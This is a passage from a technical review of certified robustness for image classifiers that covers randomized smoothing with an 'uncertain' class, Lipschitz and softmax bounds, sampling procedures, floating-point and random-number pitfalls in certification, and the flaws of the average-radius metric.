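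Chiang and colleagues developed the method for object detectors, which draw a box around each object in an image. They took the median of each box coordinate over 2,000 noisy copies with σ = 0.25 and certified against perturbations of up to 0.36. At that size, the bound uses roughly the 7th and 93rd percentiles, so a few stray boxes can make it useless. Smoothing lowered the average precision of the YOLOv3 detector on ordinary images from 48.66% to about 32%, and the certified average precision was only 4.2%.

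An actual attack on the smoothed detector lowered the share of objects found by 1.1%, and Chiang and colleagues conclude that the bound is probably loose. The low figure is also partly specific to detection, where one has to match the boxes from different copies before taking a median. An uncertainty score is a single number, so it needs no matching.

### Certified uncertainty for Dirichlet-based models

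Kopetzki and colleagues applied smoothing to the Dirichlet-based models they had attacked. Their uncertainty score was the differential entropy, which measures how widely a model's Dirichlet distribution spreads over the possible class probabilities. The score should be low for familiar inputs and high for unfamiliar ones. It has no lower limit, so the mean bound is not useful for it.

In the first version of their paper, from 2020, they classified each noisy copy as "familiar" or "unfamiliar" by comparing this score with a threshold θ, then took the majority class. This is a standard two-class smoothed classifier. For a fixed θ, it gives the same radius as median smoothing, because a majority of copies score below θ exactly when the median score is below θ. They chose θ for each model to separate familiar from unfamiliar images as accurately as possible on validation data.

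The figures below are the shares of test images that the smoothed model identified correctly with a certificate, at σ = 0.2. As in their attacks, the familiar images come from CIFAR-10 and the unfamiliar ones are photographs of house numbers.

| Model | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | House numbers, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, trained on noisy images | House numbers, trained on noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
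| PriorNet | 97.8% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 99.4% |
| PostNet | 22.2% | 99.2% | 51.8% | 92.9% |
| DDNet | 88.7% | 8.7% | 58.0% | 88.1% |
| EvNet | 58.3% | 48.1% | 56.6% | 74.4% |

With ordinary training, PriorNet and DDNet classify almost all images as familiar, PostNet classifies most as unfamiliar, and EvNet performs close to chance. Noise probably causes much of this, since it changes the scores of both familiar and unfamiliar images while the threshold stays fixed. Training on noisy images helped DDNet, PostNet and EvNet, which then had average radii of 0.36 to 0.48, but PriorNet switched to classifying almost all images as unfamiliar. Kopetzki and colleagues found no setting in which a model did equally well on familiar and unfamiliar images.

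Certified radii can mislead if read alone. At σ = 0.5, PostNet with ordinary training had an average certified radius of 1.37 on house numbers, far larger than most in the study. But it flagged every image as unfamiliar, so it was right about all the house numbers and wrong about every CIFAR-10 image. Even at σ = 0.1, this model's wrong answers were certified for 74.9% of images. Kopetzki and colleagues consider such cases worse than adversarial examples.

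In the 2021 published version, Kopetzki and colleagues report that median smoothing makes the models significantly more robust, whereas adversarial training has only a minor effect. Smoothing therefore seems worthwhile for these models, but it cannot fix a score that does not separate the two kinds of input under noise.

### One certificate or two

Median smoothing offers another way to certify that the label stays fixed and the uncertainty stays low. An operator can use the plain radius R for the label and σΦ⁻¹(q) for the median score, and both guarantees hold within the smaller of the two radii. The system returns the class with the most label votes unless the median score reaches θ. The following comparison with R_CC is an independent derivation.

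In the first running example, "confident A" has 0.70 of the votes and "uncertain" has 0.20. The plain radius is 0.47 and the median radius is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.80) = 0.42, so together they certify the smaller value, 0.42, while R_CC is 0.34. In the example where most uncertain copies come from B, "uncertain" has 0.10 of the votes. The median radius rises to 0.64 but the plain radius is still 0.47, so the pair certifies 0.47, while R_CC is larger, at 0.52.

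| Votes for confident A, uncertain, confident B | Plain radius R | Median-score radius | Smaller of the two | R_CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79, 0.10, 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 0.70, 0.24, 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| 0.50, 0.48, 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Neither method is always better, but there is a simple rule for telling which one wins. R_CC can never exceed the median-score radius. If p_U is the vote for "uncertain", then "confident A" has at most 1 − p_U, and its strongest rival has at least p_U, so

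R_CC ≤ (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(1 − p_U) − Φ⁻¹(p_U)) = σ Φ⁻¹(1 − p_U),

and the right-hand side is the median-score radius. R_CC therefore beats the pair of certificates exactly when it is larger than the plain radius, which is the case that the condition of Däubener and colleagues describes. The simple formula that uses only the winner's vote never gives such an R_CC, so the pair is then always at least as good.

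The two systems can disagree about whether an answer is confident. Suppose 50% of the copies vote for A, 1% confidently and 49% with uncertainty, while 48% are confidently B and 2% are confident in other classes. Then 51% of the copies are confident in some class, so the median score is below θ. A also has the most label votes, so the pair of tests accepts A. The smoothed classifier g_θ returns "uncertain", because that answer has 49% of the votes and B has 48%.

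The certificates limit this effect. In the first running example, "confident A" keeps at least 38% of the votes at a distance of 0.42, and "uncertain" has at most 50%. Still, R_CC is the better choice for an operator who wants the confidence to come from the accepted class itself, even where its radius is smaller.

### Lipschitz bounds

All of these guarantees apply to a smoothed model, whereas deterministic certificates apply to the original network. The simplest deterministic certificate uses a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that moving the input by a distance d changes the output by at most L × d.

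Take the logit margin, the gap between the logits of A and its nearest rival. Suppose that it is 3 at x, that it must stay above 1, and that its Lipschitz constant is 4. It can fall by at most 4 per unit of distance, so it stays above 1 within

(3 − 1) / 4 = 0.5.

The difficulty is finding a small L. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers always gives a valid one, but this assumes that a single perturbation has the largest possible effect on every layer at once. For a deep network, the product can be so large that the certified radius is too small to be useful.

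Smoothing avoids this problem. Chiang and colleagues quote a result by Salman and colleagues that σΦ⁻¹(e), where e is the average of a score between 0 and 1, has a Lipschitz constant of 1 for any network. The mean-only bound is therefore also a Lipschitz bound, and the radius of 0.38 is the distance between σΦ⁻¹(0.90) and σΦ⁻¹(0.70). Delattre and colleagues combine the two approaches, using the classifier's Lipschitz continuity to tighten smoothing certificates.

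### From logits to confidence and entropy

A bound on the logit margin becomes a confidence floor through the softmax formula. Dividing its numerator and denominator by exp(z_A) gives

p_A = 1 / (1 + Σ_k exp(z_k − z_A)),

where the sum runs over all classes other than A. If no other logit can come closer to A's than m, each term is at most exp(−m), so with K classes

p_A ≥ 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−m)).

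The number of classes matters a great deal. The table continues the Lipschitz example, with a logit margin of 3 at x, L = 4, and a required confidence of 0.70.

| Classes | Confidence guaranteed by a logit margin of 1 | Logit margin needed for 0.70 | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 1.54 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 3.04 | None |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 7.75 | None |

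A fixed logit margin can therefore certify the label while guaranteeing almost nothing about the confidence. The formula assumes that every other class is as close as the runner-up, so bounding each class separately gives a tighter guarantee. Suppose in the ten-class case the runner-up's logit is 3 below A's, the other eight are 8 below, and L = 4 holds for each gap. At a distance of 0.5, the gaps are still at least 1 and 6, and the confidence is at least 1 / (1 + 0.368 + 8 × 0.0025) = 0.72.

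Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, give the general form of this lower bound on the confidence, with a separate bound for each gap. The corresponding upper bound uses the largest possible gaps instead. They note that Bitterwolf and colleagues used that upper bound in 2020 to train detectors with guaranteed low confidence on unfamiliar inputs, which defends against overconfidence attacks.

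Interval bound propagation, the layer-by-layer calculation of ranges that the networks with an abstain class use, can bound the gaps between logits. Suppose it finds A's logit between 4 and 6 and B's between 1 and 3 over the whole ball. The gap is then at least 4 − 3 = 1. This bound may be far too cautious, because the two logits might always rise and fall together and keep a gap of 3. Wei and colleagues therefore allow direct bounds on each difference where a method can provide them.

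The exact minimum logit margin over the ball is impractical to compute for large networks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, a 2026 paper, notes that finding it is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Verifiers therefore either compute only a lower bound or use much more computation.

Bounding entropy takes one more step because it depends on all the probabilities at once. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, show how to find its maximum when each probability has a known range. The maximum occurs when the probabilities are as equal as their ranges allow while still adding up to one. In a three-class model, let A lie between 0.60 and 0.80, B between 0.10 and 0.30, and C between 0.05 and 0.15. The most even output allowed is (0.60, 0.25, 0.15), with an entropy of 0.938, so entropy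 is certified to stay below a threshold of 0.95. Without the condition on the sum, B could take its full 0.30, which would raise the bound to 0.952, and the certificate would fail.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues apply the calculation to attention weights inside language models rather than to class probabilities. An attention head distributes weights over the words of a text, and their entropy measures how concentrated they are. On 30 test sequences, ten of the twelve heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small, an early language model, passed all three of their robustness checks. One of the other two provably kept the same main target and enough weight on it, but its entropy could drift too far, just as a classifier's uncertainty can rise while its label stays the same.

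### What deterministic bounds achieve

Wei and colleagues tested their bounds on the quality of uncertainty estimates using ensembles of five networks, whose probabilities they averaged. They measured quality by the negative log-likelihood, −ln of the probability that the ensemble gives to the correct class. For the first 100 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, they computed an upper bound on this value over all perturbations within an ℓ∞ budget. The last two columns convert the averages into a typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct class.

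| ℓ∞ budget | Highest average score, MNIST | Highest average score, CIFAR-10 | Correct-class probability, MNIST | Correct-class probability, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.105 | 1.538 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| 2/256 | 0.251 | 2.014 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| 3/256 | 0.420 | 2.433 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| 4/256 | 0.690 | 2.940 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

On MNIST, the guarantee is useful for changes of two or three brightness steps. On CIFAR-10, the networks were already weak on clean images, and at 3/256 the ceiling is worse than 2.30, the score for giving all ten classes equal probability. Some of the loss comes from the attacks and some from slack in the bounds, and we can't tell from the ceiling alone how much each contributes. The calculation took about 90 seconds per image, compared with 11 to 20 seconds for older, looser bounds, but Wei and colleagues used a general-purpose solver they had not tuned for the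 task.

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) removed part of the slack by proving that the worst case of a softmax calculation over a box of logit ranges always occurs at a corner of the box, and that only a few corners need checking. For the confidence in A, that corner has A's logit at its lowest and all the others at their highest, which gives the floor above. Rezazadeh and Davoodi also proved that no method can obtain a tighter bound from the ranges alone. Any further gain has to come from knowing how the logits move together, so better softmax bounds cannot make up for logit ranges that are too wide.

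The certificates described so far hold around one input. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, also from 2026, covers every input in a range at once by tracking two inputs at most ε apart through the network together. No label guarantee can hold for all inputs unless the network always gives the same answer, since inputs on either side of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close. The method therefore checks only confident predictions. A confidence of at least τ in class A implies that A's logit exceeds every other logit by at least ln(τ/(1 − τ)), which is 2.20 for τ = 0.9. The verifier can add this condition without handling the softmax.

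The symmetric form guarantees that two nearby inputs cannot both receive a confidence of τ or more for different classes. The asymmetric form requires high confidence at only one of them. At the other input, τ is 0.5, so the required logit lead is zero and every prediction counts. Both forms rule out a change of label, as the plain radius and R_NCL aim to do, but neither stops an attacker from lowering the confidence below τ without changing the label.

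Restricting the condition to confident predictions would not be enough to rule that out for a whole range of inputs. An input whose confidence is exactly τ can usually fall below it after an arbitrarily small change, so a network that is confident on some inputs and unsure on others cannot satisfy the condition everywhere. The operator would need two thresholds and a proof that, for example, every input with a confidence of at least 0.9 keeps at least 0.7 within the budget. For a two-class network, a logit margin of at least 2.20 must then not fall below 0.85, and a Lipschitz constant of 4 for the margin would guarantee this within (2.20 − 0.85)/4 = 0.34 of every such input.

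## Estimating the radii from samples, and their size on real models

The formulas for the radii assume the vote shares are known, but an operator has to estimate them by counting answers on noisy copies of the input. By chance, the count can overstate the winner's share, which could make the computed radius too large. The certification procedure therefore uses a deliberately low estimate for the winner and a high one for its strongest rival. This shrinks the radius slightly and keeps the chance of a false certificate small, usually 0.1% per input.

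### The sampling procedure

Däubener and colleagues adapt the procedure of Cohen and colleagues so that it also estimates the runner-up's vote. It has four steps:

1. Choose the threshold θ on validation images. They draw 1,000 noisy copies of each image, start from a θ that rejects nothing and tighten it in small steps. They stop before the smoothed classifier's accuracy falls below 99% of its original value.

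2. Name the winner and the runner-up. They draw 1,000 noisy copies of the test image and count the answers, with "uncertain" as one of them. If the two most frequent answers really had equal votes, each copy that went to either of them would be like the toss of a fair coin. They name a winner only if a fair coin would produce such an uneven split with a probability of at most 0.001. The same test between the second and third answers names the runner-up.

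3. Bound the two votes. They draw 100,000 new copies and compute a lower bound on the winner's vote and an upper bound on the runner-up's. The copies have to be new, because the winner of the first batch may owe part of its lead to luck.

4. Put the two bounds into the formula for the radius.

If step 2 names no winner, the procedure returns nothing and the certification fails. If it names a winner but no runner-up, the procedure uses the simple formula σΦ⁻¹(p_A,θ), which corresponds to a single rival holding all the remaining votes. The test found a runner-up for only about 30% of images. The procedure also uses the simple formula if the two bounds add up to more than 1, which can happen when two answers share almost all the votes.

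The bounds in step 3 are Clopper-Pearson intervals, a method from 1934. The lower bound is the smallest vote share that would have more than a 0.0005 probability of producing a count at least as high as the observed one. The 0.0005 is half of the allowed error of 0.001, and the other half is used for the runner-up's upper bound.

Suppose that σ = 0.5 and that the 100,000 copies split into 70,000 for "confident A", 20,000 for "uncertain", 8,000 for "confident B" and 2,000 for the rest. The lower bound for A is 0.6952, the upper bound for "uncertain" is 0.2042, and

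R_CC = 0.25 × (Φ⁻¹(0.6952) − Φ⁻¹(0.2042)) = 0.25 × (0.511 + 0.827) = 0.334.

With the exact shares of 0.70 and 0.20, the radius would be 0.342, so sampling costs about 2% of it. Using the simple formula would cost much more, since it gives 0.256 for the same counts. The loss from sampling grows quickly with fewer copies:

| Copies in step 3 | Lower bound for A | Upper bound for "uncertain" | R_CC |
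|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.650 | 0.245 | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 0.685 | 0.214 | 0.32 |
| 100,000 | 0.695 | 0.204 | 0.33 |
| Exact shares | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.34 |

### The largest radius a sample can certify

Even if all 100,000 copies return the same answer, the true vote might be slightly below 1. The lower bound is then 0.001^(1/100,000) = 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) = 3.81. No image can therefore have a certified radius above 3.81σ, however robust the network is, so certified accuracy is zero beyond a radius of 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and 1.91 for σ = 0.5.

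Drawing more copies barely increases the certified radius. Certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 220,000 copies that all agree, and 5σ takes about 24 million. An operator who needs larger radii has to use stronger noise, which lowers accuracy.

A small part of the loss is avoidable. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, points out that Clopper-Pearson intervals are wider than necessary because a count can take only whole values. With 100 copies, the interval never excludes a true vote share above 0.933, so its chance of error there is zero instead of the permitted 0.1%. Voráček adds one random number to the calculation, which brings the chance of error to exactly 0.1%, and proves that no valid interval is tighter. This helps most when the vote share is close to 1. With 100,000 copies that all agree, it typically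 raises the ceiling from 3.81σ to about 3.84σ.

### "Uncertain" answers and failed certifications

More copies can resolve a failed certification but do not change a genuine "uncertain" result. In the earlier example, with votes of 0.48 for A and 0.47 for B, A would lead by about 10 in a batch of 1,000 copies. Chance could easily produce that lead if A and B were equally likely, so step 2 names no winner. The test would need about 100,000 copies to detect the lead. Cohen and colleagues found that a test of this kind, run on ordinary ImageNet photographs with σ = 0.25, failed on 12% of them with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

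Däubener and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results show that failed certifications can reduce accuracy more than the "uncertain" class does. Without any statistical test, a majority vote over 1,000 copies gave the correct label for 77.89% of the test images. Adding the "uncertain" class, with entropy as the score, lowered this to 77.78%. Requiring a positive certified radius lowered accuracy to 74.78% without the class and 73.67% with it. Most of the roughly four-point drop from the first figure to the last comes from images where the vote is too close to certify from the sample.

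### Whether the error really stays at 0.1%

Because Cohen and colleagues use the simple formula, naming the wrong winner from the first batch adds nothing to the error. Their procedure returns a radius only if the lower bound exceeds one half, and an answer with more than half the votes must be the true winner.

A mistake about the runner-up, by contrast, can make the radius too large. If C has more votes than B but the test names B, the upper bound on B's vote may not cover C's. Däubener and colleagues limit the chance of a naming mistake to 0.001 and the chance that a bound is wrong to another 0.001. Their proof for the radius uses only the second figure, as if the test always named the right runner-up. The chance of either mistake is at most 0.002, twice the stated error.

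The practical effect is probably small. A wrong name is likely only if B and C have nearly equal votes, and then the upper bound on B's vote will usually cover C's as well. The problem can also be removed with little loss in radius. Delattre and colleagues, who criticise a similar shortcut in earlier work, divide the allowed error among all classes and bound every vote. For the counts above, eleven bounds with an error of 0.001/11 each give a radius of 0.333 instead of 0.334.

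With 1,000 classes and few copies, this division shrinks the radius more, so Delattre and colleagues also propose grouping the classes into the winner, the runner-up and everything else. If the third group has more votes than the runner-up, they split off some of its classes. In the example, the groups are A with 70,000 copies, "uncertain" with 20,000 and the rest with 10,000. Three bounds with an error of 0.001/3 each cover every answer, and the radius is again 0.334.

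Approximate intervals cause a more serious error. The usual textbook interval, the observed share plus or minus a multiple of √(p(1 − p)/n), has zero width when all copies agree, so 100 agreeing copies would imply an unlimited radius. For the same 100 copies, the exact interval gives a lower bound of 0.933 and, with σ = 0.5, a radius of 0.75. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) warns against approximate intervals because they risk overestimation in small samples and for extreme probabilities.

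It is also a mistake to draw more copies and repeat the test if 100,000 are not enough, because the first attempt has already used up the permitted error.

The 0.1% applies to the random draws for one input. A system that certifies 10,000 inputs should expect up to ten false certificates.

### Rounding errors and bad random numbers

The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic and true Gaussian noise, but computers provide neither. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics*, give a short function that exploits inexact arithmetic. It subtracts 210/255 from its input, adds 210/255 back and checks whether the result equals the input.

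In exact arithmetic the answer is always yes, but a computer rounds after each step, so the answer depends on where the input came from. Noisy copies of the number 210/255 practically always pass the check, while only 46% of noisy copies of 0 do. The smoothed classifier therefore returns "yes" at 210/255 and "no" at 0, which is 0.82 away. Yet with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies that all pass, the standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.9 around 210/255.

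The proof relies on the overlap between the noisy copies of neighbouring inputs, and rounding can destroy this overlap. Voráček and Hein show this for CIFAR-10 images in which at least half of the 3,072 values are above 4/255. Each such image has a neighbour, at most 2/255 away in every value, for which a noisy copy of the original image has a probability of at most 0.99^1536 (about 2 in 10 million) of also being a possible noisy copy of the neighbour. They use this to construct a classifier that the standard procedure certifies at radius 3 on all of the first 1,000 test images (sorted into two classes), although each image has an adversarial example within distance 1.

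They compare the possible abuse to the diesel scandal, in which car makers detected laboratory tests and cheated on them. A company that knew the test images could combine such a function with an ordinary network and get excellent certificates on those images. The certificates also fail if the base classifier's answers depend on earlier queries, as they would if it changed its behaviour after a million calls.

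Voráček and Hein's remedy is to round every noisy image to a fixed grid of brightness steps and draw the rounded values directly, using only random integers. The resulting certificate is valid for the network with the rounding step in front of it. In their counterexample, the radius drops to 0.6, which is correct. On a CIFAR-10 network, certifying an image took 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82 when they reused the same noise for all images, and certified accuracy changed by at most 0.4 percentage points. The false certificates therefore seem to require a specially built function, but the remedy adds almost no computation time for images. It works for any base classifier, including one with an "uncertain" class.

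An attacker can also tamper with the noise. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, altered the default random number generator in the Python library NumPy. It produces 64-bit integers, which the software turns into Gaussian noise by using some bits to pick a slice of the bell curve, one bit for the sign and the rest for the position within the slice. Changing one bit in every 64 could overstate or understate robustness by a factor of up to 81. The altered generator still passed the randomness tests that NIST, the US standards agency, recommends.

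### Cheaper certification

Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to run a network 100,000 times on a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds on an ImageNet image, using a 2019-era graphics card. A prediction without a certificate is much faster, since 100 copies of an ImageNet image took 0.15 seconds.

An operator often needs to know only whether the radius exceeds a fixed budget r. By the simple formula, it does if the vote for "confident A" is above Φ(r/σ). In the running example with σ = 0.5, this threshold is 0.58 for r = 0.10 and 0.69 for r = 0.25. The true vote is 0.70, so about 165 copies would typically suffice for the smaller budget and about 28,000 for the larger. The number of copies needed therefore depends on the true vote, which the operator doesn't know in advance.

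Voráček solves this with confidence sequences, which give a new interval for the vote share after every copy and keep the chance that any of these intervals is wrong to at most 0.1%. In one version, each possible vote share p has an imaginary gambler, who starts with 1 unit and bets on whether the next copy will return A, at odds that would be fair if p were the true share. In a fair game, the chance of ever reaching 1,000 units is at most 1 in 1,000, so the interval excludes p once its gambler reaches that sum. The operator stops as soon as all the remaining values lie on the same side of the required share.

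On a CIFAR-10 network, this took an average of 531 copies for a radius of 0.5 and 2,130 for a radius of 2. An earlier adaptive method, which tries a few fixed sample sizes in turn, needed 1,976 and 4,623. The newer method applies directly to R_CC because each copy either returns "confident A" or does not.

Zargarbashi and colleagues instead replace the certificate with a proxy that takes little compute. An input passes the proxy if the network's score on a single noisy copy exceeds a cutoff. To set the cutoff, they run the full certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled images. They count every image that fails the certificate but passes the proxy as a possible false approval, and choose the cutoff to keep these rare.

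Suppose that at most 5% of future inputs may get a false approval. An attacker can raise this rate, so it must be lower on clean images. By the half-space argument, the clean rate can be at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ), which is 2.7% for r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5. With 500 images, the method allows 12 possible false approvals at this radius and one at r = 0.5. At r = 0.75, the permitted rate is so low that even zero possible false approvals among 500 images would not establish it.

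On ImageNet with r = 0.14, the full method used 2,000 network runs per image and certified 70.06% of images. The proxy certified 56.11% with 51 runs, 50 of which only determine the label. Its actual rate of false approvals was 2.29%. When Zargarbashi and colleagues ran the full certificate on every image that the proxy rejected, they certified 72.35% with 829 runs on average.

The saving comes with a weaker guarantee. The 5% error rate is an average over future inputs, and the error can be higher for a particular class or if the inputs change over time. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend the proxy for uses that tolerate such errors, such as auditing large datasets. They did not test it on R_CC, but their method accepts any valid yes-or-no certificate, so "R_CC is at least 0.14" should work too.

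Deterministic certificates also take a single run and have no sampling error, but they certify fewer images. The best one in the comparison by Zargarbashi and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a radius of 0.14, compared with 56.08% for randomized smoothing.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Däubener and colleagues measured all three radii on 900 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 ImageNet images, using existing networks without retraining them. Some of the networks were trained on images with Gaussian noise, and others on images with both noise and adversarial perturbations. The rest consisted of a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The ImageNet classifier was a vision transformer, and the CIFAR-10 classifier was a network trained with CCAT, the method that teaches a network to lose confidence under attack.

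The table gives certified accuracies in percent, with entropy as the uncertainty score. The sampling procedure computes R_NCL by counting "confident A" and "uncertain" as one answer. The R_NCL figures therefore hold for merged votes, and a smoothed classifier that returns the most frequent single answer may still make confident mistakes within this radius.

| Network and noise level σ | Radius 0, R_CC | Radius 0, R | Radius 0.6, R_CC | Radius 0.6, R | Radius 0.6, R_NCL (merged) |
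|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noise training, 0.25 | 73.67 | 74.78 | 34.67 | 35.00 | 35.22 |
| CIFAR-10, noise and attacks, 0.25 | 76.00 | 76.89 | 48.33 | 49.11 | 49.67 |
| CIFAR-10, denoiser and CCAT, 0.25 | 75.22 | 75.89 | 27.89 | 34.00 | 34.89 |
| CIFAR-10, denoiser and CCAT, 0.3 | 70.44 | 71.67 | 28.89 | 33.11 | 34.33 |
| ImageNet, noise training, 0.25 | 68.60 | 69.30 | 48.30 | 48.60 | 48.80 |
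| ImageNet, noise and attacks, 0.25 | 66.20 | 67.20 | 55.10 | 55.60 | 55.70 |
| ImageNet, noise training, 0.5 | 60.60 | 61.10 | 47.30 | 47.50 | 47.60 |
| ImageNet, noise and attacks, 0.5 | 57.80 | 58.60 | 49.50 | 50.10 | 50.20 |
| ImageNet, denoiser and transformer, 0.5 | 59.50 | 60.30 | 43.70 | 44.20 | 44.60 |

For most networks, certifying low uncertainty as well as the label lowers certified accuracy by less than one percentage point at a radius of 0.6. For the CCAT network with σ = 0.25, the drop is about six points, because its training makes it uncertain on many of the noisy copies. At a radius of 0.8, its certified accuracy is 14.00% under R_CC and 23.67% under the plain radius. Training a network to lose confidence under attack thus makes it easier for an attacker to raise its uncertainty.

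The difference is small for the other networks because the threshold is lenient and leaves few noisy copies uncertain. An operator might want a much stricter threshold, like the one in Gogulapati's system, which withheld 15% of ordinary images. Däubener and colleagues also tried thresholds that lowered validation accuracy by 0.5%, 2% and 5% on the networks trained with noise and attacks. Stricter thresholds moved both R_CC and R_NCL further from the plain radius.

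### Changes for individual images

The table compares the radii for each image that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and confidently. This comparison shows why the accuracies are so close.

| Network and noise level σ | R_CC larger than R | Equal | R_CC smaller than R |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noise training, 0.25 | 5.40% | 49.78% | 44.83% |
| CIFAR-10, noise and attacks, 0.25 | 2.19% | 66.67% | 31.14% |
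| CIFAR-10, denoiser and CCAT, 0.25 | 6.48% | 6.77% | 86.75% |
| CIFAR-10, denoiser and CCAT, 0.3 | 8.20% | 4.33% | 87.46% |
| ImageNet, noise training, 0.25 | 1.45% | 85.63% | 12.92% |
| ImageNet, noise and attacks, 0.25 | 0.60% | 95.32% | 4.08% |
| ImageNet, noise training, 0.5 | 3.12% | 83.91% | 12.97% |
| ImageNet, noise and attacks, 0.5 | 0.69% | 85.37% | 13.94% |
| ImageNet, denoiser and transformer, 0.5 | 6.12% | 68.93% | 24.96% |

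The radii are equal when almost no noisy copy is uncertain. Among the images with a smaller R_CC, more than half have no identifiable runner-up. When the test identifies one, the runner-up is "uncertain" in about a quarter of cases. Those are the images on which an attacker would most easily cause the prediction to be withheld.

The images with a larger R_CC confirm that the effect predicted by the theory occurs in practice, but sampling alone can also produce it. Suppose that A has 0.90 of the plain votes and that B and C have 0.05 each. The test cannot identify a runner-up because B and C are tied, so the simple formula applies and estimates R at 0.63 for σ = 0.5. If the threshold then turns 0.08 of the votes, all from B and C, into "uncertain", the test identifies "uncertain" as the runner-up, and the estimate of R_CC is 0.66. With exact vote shares, R would be 0.73 and R_CC 0.67. Däubener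 and colleagues do not report how many of the gains arise in this way.

### Entropy, confidence and margin

The choice of uncertainty score matters more than the certified accuracies suggest. The table below shows the average change per image relative to the plain radius. For each score, Däubener and colleagues again set the threshold to lose at most 1% of validation accuracy. The R_NCL columns are for merged votes.

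| Network and noise level σ | R_CC, entropy | R_CC, margin | R_NCL, entropy | R_NCL, margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noise training, 0.25 | −2.67% | −9.0% | +3.86% | +14.27% |
| CIFAR-10, noise and attacks, 0.25 | −2.40% | −7.44% | +2.19% | +10.66% |
| CIFAR-10, denoiser and CCAT, 0.25 | −10.80% | −14.38% | +6.36% | +15.52% |
| CIFAR-10, denoiser and CCAT, 0.3 | −8.60% | −11.75% | +13.67% | +20.93% |
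| ImageNet, noise training, 0.25 | −1.22% | −4.98% | +1.03% | +9.17% |
| ImageNet, noise and attacks, 0.25 | −0.81% | −4.29% | +0.21% | +6.78% |
| ImageNet, noise training, 0.5 | +0.49% | −3.74% | +1.56% | +9.57% |
| ImageNet, noise and attacks, 0.5 | −1.72% | −4.71% | +0.77% | +7.12% |
| ImageNet, denoiser and transformer, 0.5 | −1.31% | −1.40% | +2.97% | +13.23% |

The margin gives the largest R_NCL for every network. It also gives the smallest R_CC for every network except the transformer, where one minus the confidence lowers R_CC the most, by 2.36%. For the other networks, one minus the confidence usually falls between entropy and the margin. Däubener and colleagues recommend the margin if confident mistakes are the main danger. By these figures, entropy is the better choice against uncertainty-raising attacks, although for the transformer it is nearly equal to the margin.

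These comparisons do not hold the number of uncertain copies constant. A margin threshold that lowers accuracy by 1% may label many more copies uncertain than an entropy threshold that lowers it by the same amount, and each vote that moves from B to "uncertain" raises R_NCL.

The only positive figure for R_CC, +0.49%, comes from a network on which the radius grew for 3.12% of images and shrank for 12.97%. An average of relative changes can be positive even when more radii shrink than grow, since an image whose radius rises from 0.01 to 0.05 contributes +400%.

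### Unfamiliar images

Däubener and colleagues also tested whether the smoothed classifier becomes uncertain about images from outside its classes. They tested CIFAR-10 networks on 200 images of telephones and keyboards from CIFAR-100. With the margin as the score, the classifier returned "uncertain" more often for these than for ordinary CIFAR-10 images, a signal unavailable from a smoothed classifier that must return a class. "Uncertain" was also more often the runner-up.

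The result did not hold on ImageNet. Most networks showed hardly any difference between ordinary images and ImageNet-O, a collection of difficult unfamiliar photographs. Only the vision transformer was uncertain on noticeably more of the noisy copies of ImageNet-O photographs than of ordinary images. Däubener and colleagues suggest that the noise may destroy the details that make these photographs unfamiliar.

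### Why the average radius misleads

Papers on randomized smoothing often rank methods by average certified radius, which counts a wrongly classified image as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, show that a classifier that always returns the same class can score arbitrarily well. It gets the largest certifiable radius on every image of that class, and that radius grows with the number of noisy copies sampled.

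Their example has two equally common classes and σ = 1. One classifier always returns the first class, and the other gives the correct class 90% of the votes on every image.

| Noisy copies | Always the same class | Correct with 90% of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking changes twice, although the classifiers stay the same. With more than 200 copies, the useless one always wins.

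The average radius also rises when a model improves on images that are already easy. Raising a vote from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about as much radius as raising it from 0.5 to 0.78. Sun and colleagues exploited this by dropping hard images from the training set, showing the network easy ones more often and adjusting the noise to make easy images harder. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, this raised the average radius from 0.562 to 0.760, slightly above the previous best of 0.757, but accuracy at radius 0 fell from 68.7% to 59.3%.

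They recommend reporting certified accuracy at several radii, or the whole distribution of the winning votes. Averages of the uncertainty-aware radii can also mislead, because a high average R_CC can come from a few very easy images, and the average R_NCL would be unlimited for a model that is always uncertain.

### Stronger base models

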